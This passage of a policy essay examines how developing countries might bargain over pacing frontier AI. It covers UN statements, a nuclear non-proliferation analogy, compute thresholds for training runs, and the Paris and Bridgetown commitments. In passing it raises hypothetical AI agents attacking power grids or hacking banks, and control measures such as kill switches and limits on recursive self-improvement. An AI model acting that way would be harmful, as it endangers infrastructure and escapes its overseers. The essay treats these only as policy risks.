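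The United States and China disagreed in the Council but had agreed that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The two governments need to be able to talk immediately if an AI agent starts attacking power grids, but other countries would not be connected to the hotline. Liberia, which wanted the Council to prepare before a disaster, would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass the information on.

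Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls for a slowdown seriously and welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely. But he said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. He warned the Council that a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). He said everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage them.

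Dar wanted decisions to go through UN forums that every country can join. He did not argue that Pakistan should have the right to build dangerous models. The UN route would protect Pakistan from a private deal among the leaders, but it would take longer than the six to twelve months in Amodei's forecast. Dar also said Pakistan was becoming a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, so he was not relying on the UN alone.

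Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, DR Congo's foreign minister, was less concerned with the pace of AI development than with who writes the rules. She said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" and should not simply receive standards that others wrote. She could support a strict limit if her government had helped to draft it.

### Disagreement in the General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Developing countries wanted more influence, but their speeches otherwise had little in common.

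Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, came closest to rejecting putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said, although he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. Kenya's president, by contrast, was asking for mandatory tests, although both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to regulation in general. He promised not to regulate in advance and offered tax incentives, as well as limited liability for companies that operate AI agents. He wanted to attract foreign companies to Argentina, and strict rules elsewhere might help him do so. This is one reason advocates of pacing can't deal only with the countries that have the most compute today.

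S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, defended each nation's right to develop its own models to suit its own goals. He did not say whether that right had an upper limit. India could probably accept tests for the most capable models, but a cap on national compute would threaten the public pool it has just built.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that a technology that will affect every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, and Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI. None of these requests requires frontier development to speed up or slow down.

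Some governments outside the richest group were therefore willing to support strong controls, others distrusted them, and most of those whose speeches Jahangir and Hendrix describe took no clear position on the pace of AI development. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN panel of AI experts, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and governments have the power to slow AI. She thought the UN could ensure that other countries are not just "the track that the AI race is run on". For that to happen, developing countries would need something to offer the governments that have this power.

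### The nuclear bargain

People who want to combine access with restraint often start with the example of nuclear energy. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the UN General Assembly. Under his plan, other countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and an international agency would monitor nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957.

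The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a wider bargain. The five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a device before 1967, promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information.

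In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and prevent other countries from undermining those two commitments. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to share the benefits: providing resources such as compute, providing access to AI systems, and passing on some of the money the systems earn. The money could be the most useful to a small country, because the government could spend it on clinics if it didn't need GPUs.

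In AI, most developing countries have no frontier programme to give up. They could still offer other things, and a possible exchange might look like this:

| Who | What they would give | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies and their governments | Tests before release and a slower pace for the riskiest work | Evaluators inside the companies, records of large training runs |
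| Donor governments | GPU-hours, model access, training for local testers | Users' logs and published accounts |
| Developing countries with large data centres | A promise not to host unsupervised frontier training | Chip and electricity records, inspections |
| Developing countries without them | Incident reports, tests in local languages, purchasing rules that favour tested models | Published reports and contracts |

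The third row matters most to advocates of pacing. If American companies accepted a limit on how fast they develop AI, a developer that wanted to avoid it might look for a country with cheap power and little scrutiny. Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf states could agree to turn such developers away, and could reasonably ask for chips or money in return.

Malawi is unlikely to attract a frontier data centre, so its promise to refuse one would be worth very little. Its tests in Chichewa and its vote at the UN would be useful. But if donors paid only for restraint, they would pay Malaysia and ignore Malawi, so the poorest countries would do better to negotiate as a group. The proposed Global Fund would still matter because it is based on need.

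### Checking an exchange

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, check the measurements against a country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved the material. They mainly aim to notice in time if enough for a bomb is missing, an amount the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

An AI inspector would look for enough computing power in one place to cross a set threshold. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ calculations for a single training run, the figure California uses to define a frontier model. To reach it in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. They would draw about 45 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. An inspector could detect that from electricity bills and chip sales without reading the model's code.

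It would be much harder to learn what the chips were doing. The same cluster could be training a dangerous model or answering questions for millions of people. A company could also split the work among several sites. Inspectors would need the data centre's records or tools built into the chips to report their use, and a government might refuse both for fear of spying.

Amodei's evaluators could fill part of this gap, because they would work inside the company and see how it trains its models. Developing countries that want to trust the results could ask for some of their own specialists to join these teams. The companies may worry about leaks, but these specialists can sign the same confidentiality agreements as the other evaluators.

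The access promised in return would be easier to check, since users could count the GPU-hours they received. The nuclear treaty does little to enforce what countries without weapons were promised in return. The IAEA inspects their nuclear material, but no comparable inspectors enforce the promise to disarm or judge whether other countries share enough technology with them. In an AI agreement, developing countries could ask for GPU-hours in stages and take on further obligations only as each stage arrived.

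### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear history gives both sides reasons for caution. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for its first nuclear test in 1974 it used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A compute supplier could worry that a customer will similarly use its compute for a purpose it didn't intend. Unlike Canada, which had supplied a physical reactor, the supplier can switch off a customer's remote access, but this power also makes the customer dependent on the supplier.

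Pakistan has also stayed outside the treaty, and its people remember how much power a supplier has. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an article in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, recounts decades of American sanctions over the country's nuclear programme. "Expertise was never really shared. It was leased," it concludes, and it argues that American chip rules follow the same pattern. The article is harsh on the United States and rather gentle on China, whose president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Those places would be useful, but China could also withdraw them.

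South Africa and Kazakhstan fared better. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory after independence. Both signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in 2026. This shouldn't be given too much weight, but their leaders can at least say that giving up nuclear weapons did not cut their countries off from peaceful technology.

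The technical differences are more serious. A power reactor usually runs on uranium enriched far too little for a bomb, so inspectors can look for material above a certain level of enrichment. But the same AI model can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief. Uranium is also heavy and hard to obtain, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in minutes. An inspection agency that found one illegal copy couldn't know how many others there were.

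The treaty also draws a fixed line, based on whether a country had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. AI has no comparable event, and the abilities that seem dangerous today may be ordinary in three years. An AI treaty that named the current leaders as permanent exceptions would create the gatekeeping Dar warned against, and India would presumably refuse to sign it, as it refused to sign the nuclear treaty.

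Companies hold most frontier AI, so an American president could promise access that OpenAI or Anthropic would have to provide. The government might pay them, or make access a condition of a licence, but it would need a firmer legal basis than the voluntary arrangements it has now.

Mid-sized economies may prefer not to depend on such promises. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for what it calls "bridge powers" to pool compute, energy, talent and data and develop competitive frontier models together. This would give them more bargaining power than a GPU allowance. But it would add another competitor to a race that Amodei wants to slow, and a group of rich European countries wouldn't necessarily help Malawi. The project's founders could reduce both problems by accepting the same tests as the American companies and reserving some compute for poorer members.

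### Would a frontier threshold reach developing countries?

Existing laws give some idea of where a threshold might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may carry systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. California's threshold is 10²⁶. The table estimates how long various clusters would need to reach each threshold if all their chips were H100s running at 40% of maximum speed.

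| Cluster | H100s | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's possible share of the Global Fund | 78 | 10 years | 103 years |
| Cassava's planned GPUs in Africa | 2,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Sarvam's block in India | 4,096 | 71 days | 2 years |
| India's whole public pool | 38,231 | 8 days | 77 days |

The last row overstates India's capacity, since the country's pool includes weaker chips and belongs to many suppliers who couldn't easily connect their chips for a single run. Sarvam had its block for six months, but training a model with 105 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take at most about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below both thresholds.

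At today's thresholds, a rule on training would have no noticeable effect on most developing countries. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model or a Kenyan institute that tests one uses far less compute than the thresholds. India is the main exception among the countries in the table, but the rule would affect only the largest models it hopes to train.

This could change even if the rule's purpose stayed the same. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and Sarvam's block could train it in about three months. Regulators would then have to either keep the threshold and leave dangerous models uncovered, or lower it and begin to cover companies in countries that had no part in causing the problem.

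A threshold based on what a model can do, which the Finnish and Norwegian call seems to imply, avoids some of this difficulty. It could allow a harmless large model while blocking a small one that could attack a power grid. But somebody has to run the tests and decide what counts as dangerous. If only American and British institutes could do that, a developer in Bengaluru would depend on their judgement. With local evaluators, India could challenge a bad result, so compute and testing skills would help make a strict rule fair.

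Rules that delay frontier models would also affect countries that only use AI, since users in Lagos would wait as well as users in London. The worst outcome for these countries would be a rule that let American companies use new models at home while everyone else waited. Developing countries can accept a delay for safety more easily if it applies to everyone.

### From Paris to Bridgetown

In November 2026, France tried to turn concern about AI into commitments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that participants want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said the text was weak on enforcement (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). President Emmanuel Macron later argued that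 companies should have to accept its principles before they get access to markets. Large developing countries could also use market access as leverage, as India had already shown with Grok.

In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wants talks with China on safety while the United States is "holding the line on export controls". He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. By early December, OpenAI also wanted to pace the frontier, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

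The speed limit could be the least harmful part for developing countries, because it concerns AI that builds better AI inside a handful of companies, which has little to do with uses such as crop forecasting in Kenya. The export controls are harder to reconcile with wide access, because they restrict other countries as well as China.

A summit in Barbados came closest to combining requests for AI safety and computing power. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes and civil society attended the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage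 AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Neither request depended on the other, and Xinhua reported no sum of money or number of GPUs.

In Bridgetown, António Guterres requested a framework for AI risks within a year, saying AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models and support so that every country could apply the rules. Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed that AI was in some ways outpacing safety but wanted it to spread faster in the Global South. Slowing development and widening access are compatible, since a company can hold back its next model while it helps more people use an existing one.

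Mottley wanted a different safeguard, agreeing that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency. She thought the switch should be a condition of sale, and also agreed that a company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The switch would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, provided its ministries had another one to use, but not from a swarm that attacked from abroad. Barbados would therefore still need the companies to accept limits in their home countries.

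The second Global Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, has to find common ground among governments that range from Kenya's to Argentina's. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that the UN's breadth gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement difficult. Developing countries don't have to wait for the Dialogue, because any member can introduce a General Assembly resolution at any time, as Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, pointed out to Stokel-Walker. Pakistan could propose one that supports tests and limits for the largest developers, guarantees smaller countries room to grow, and states how many GPU-hours donors will provide.
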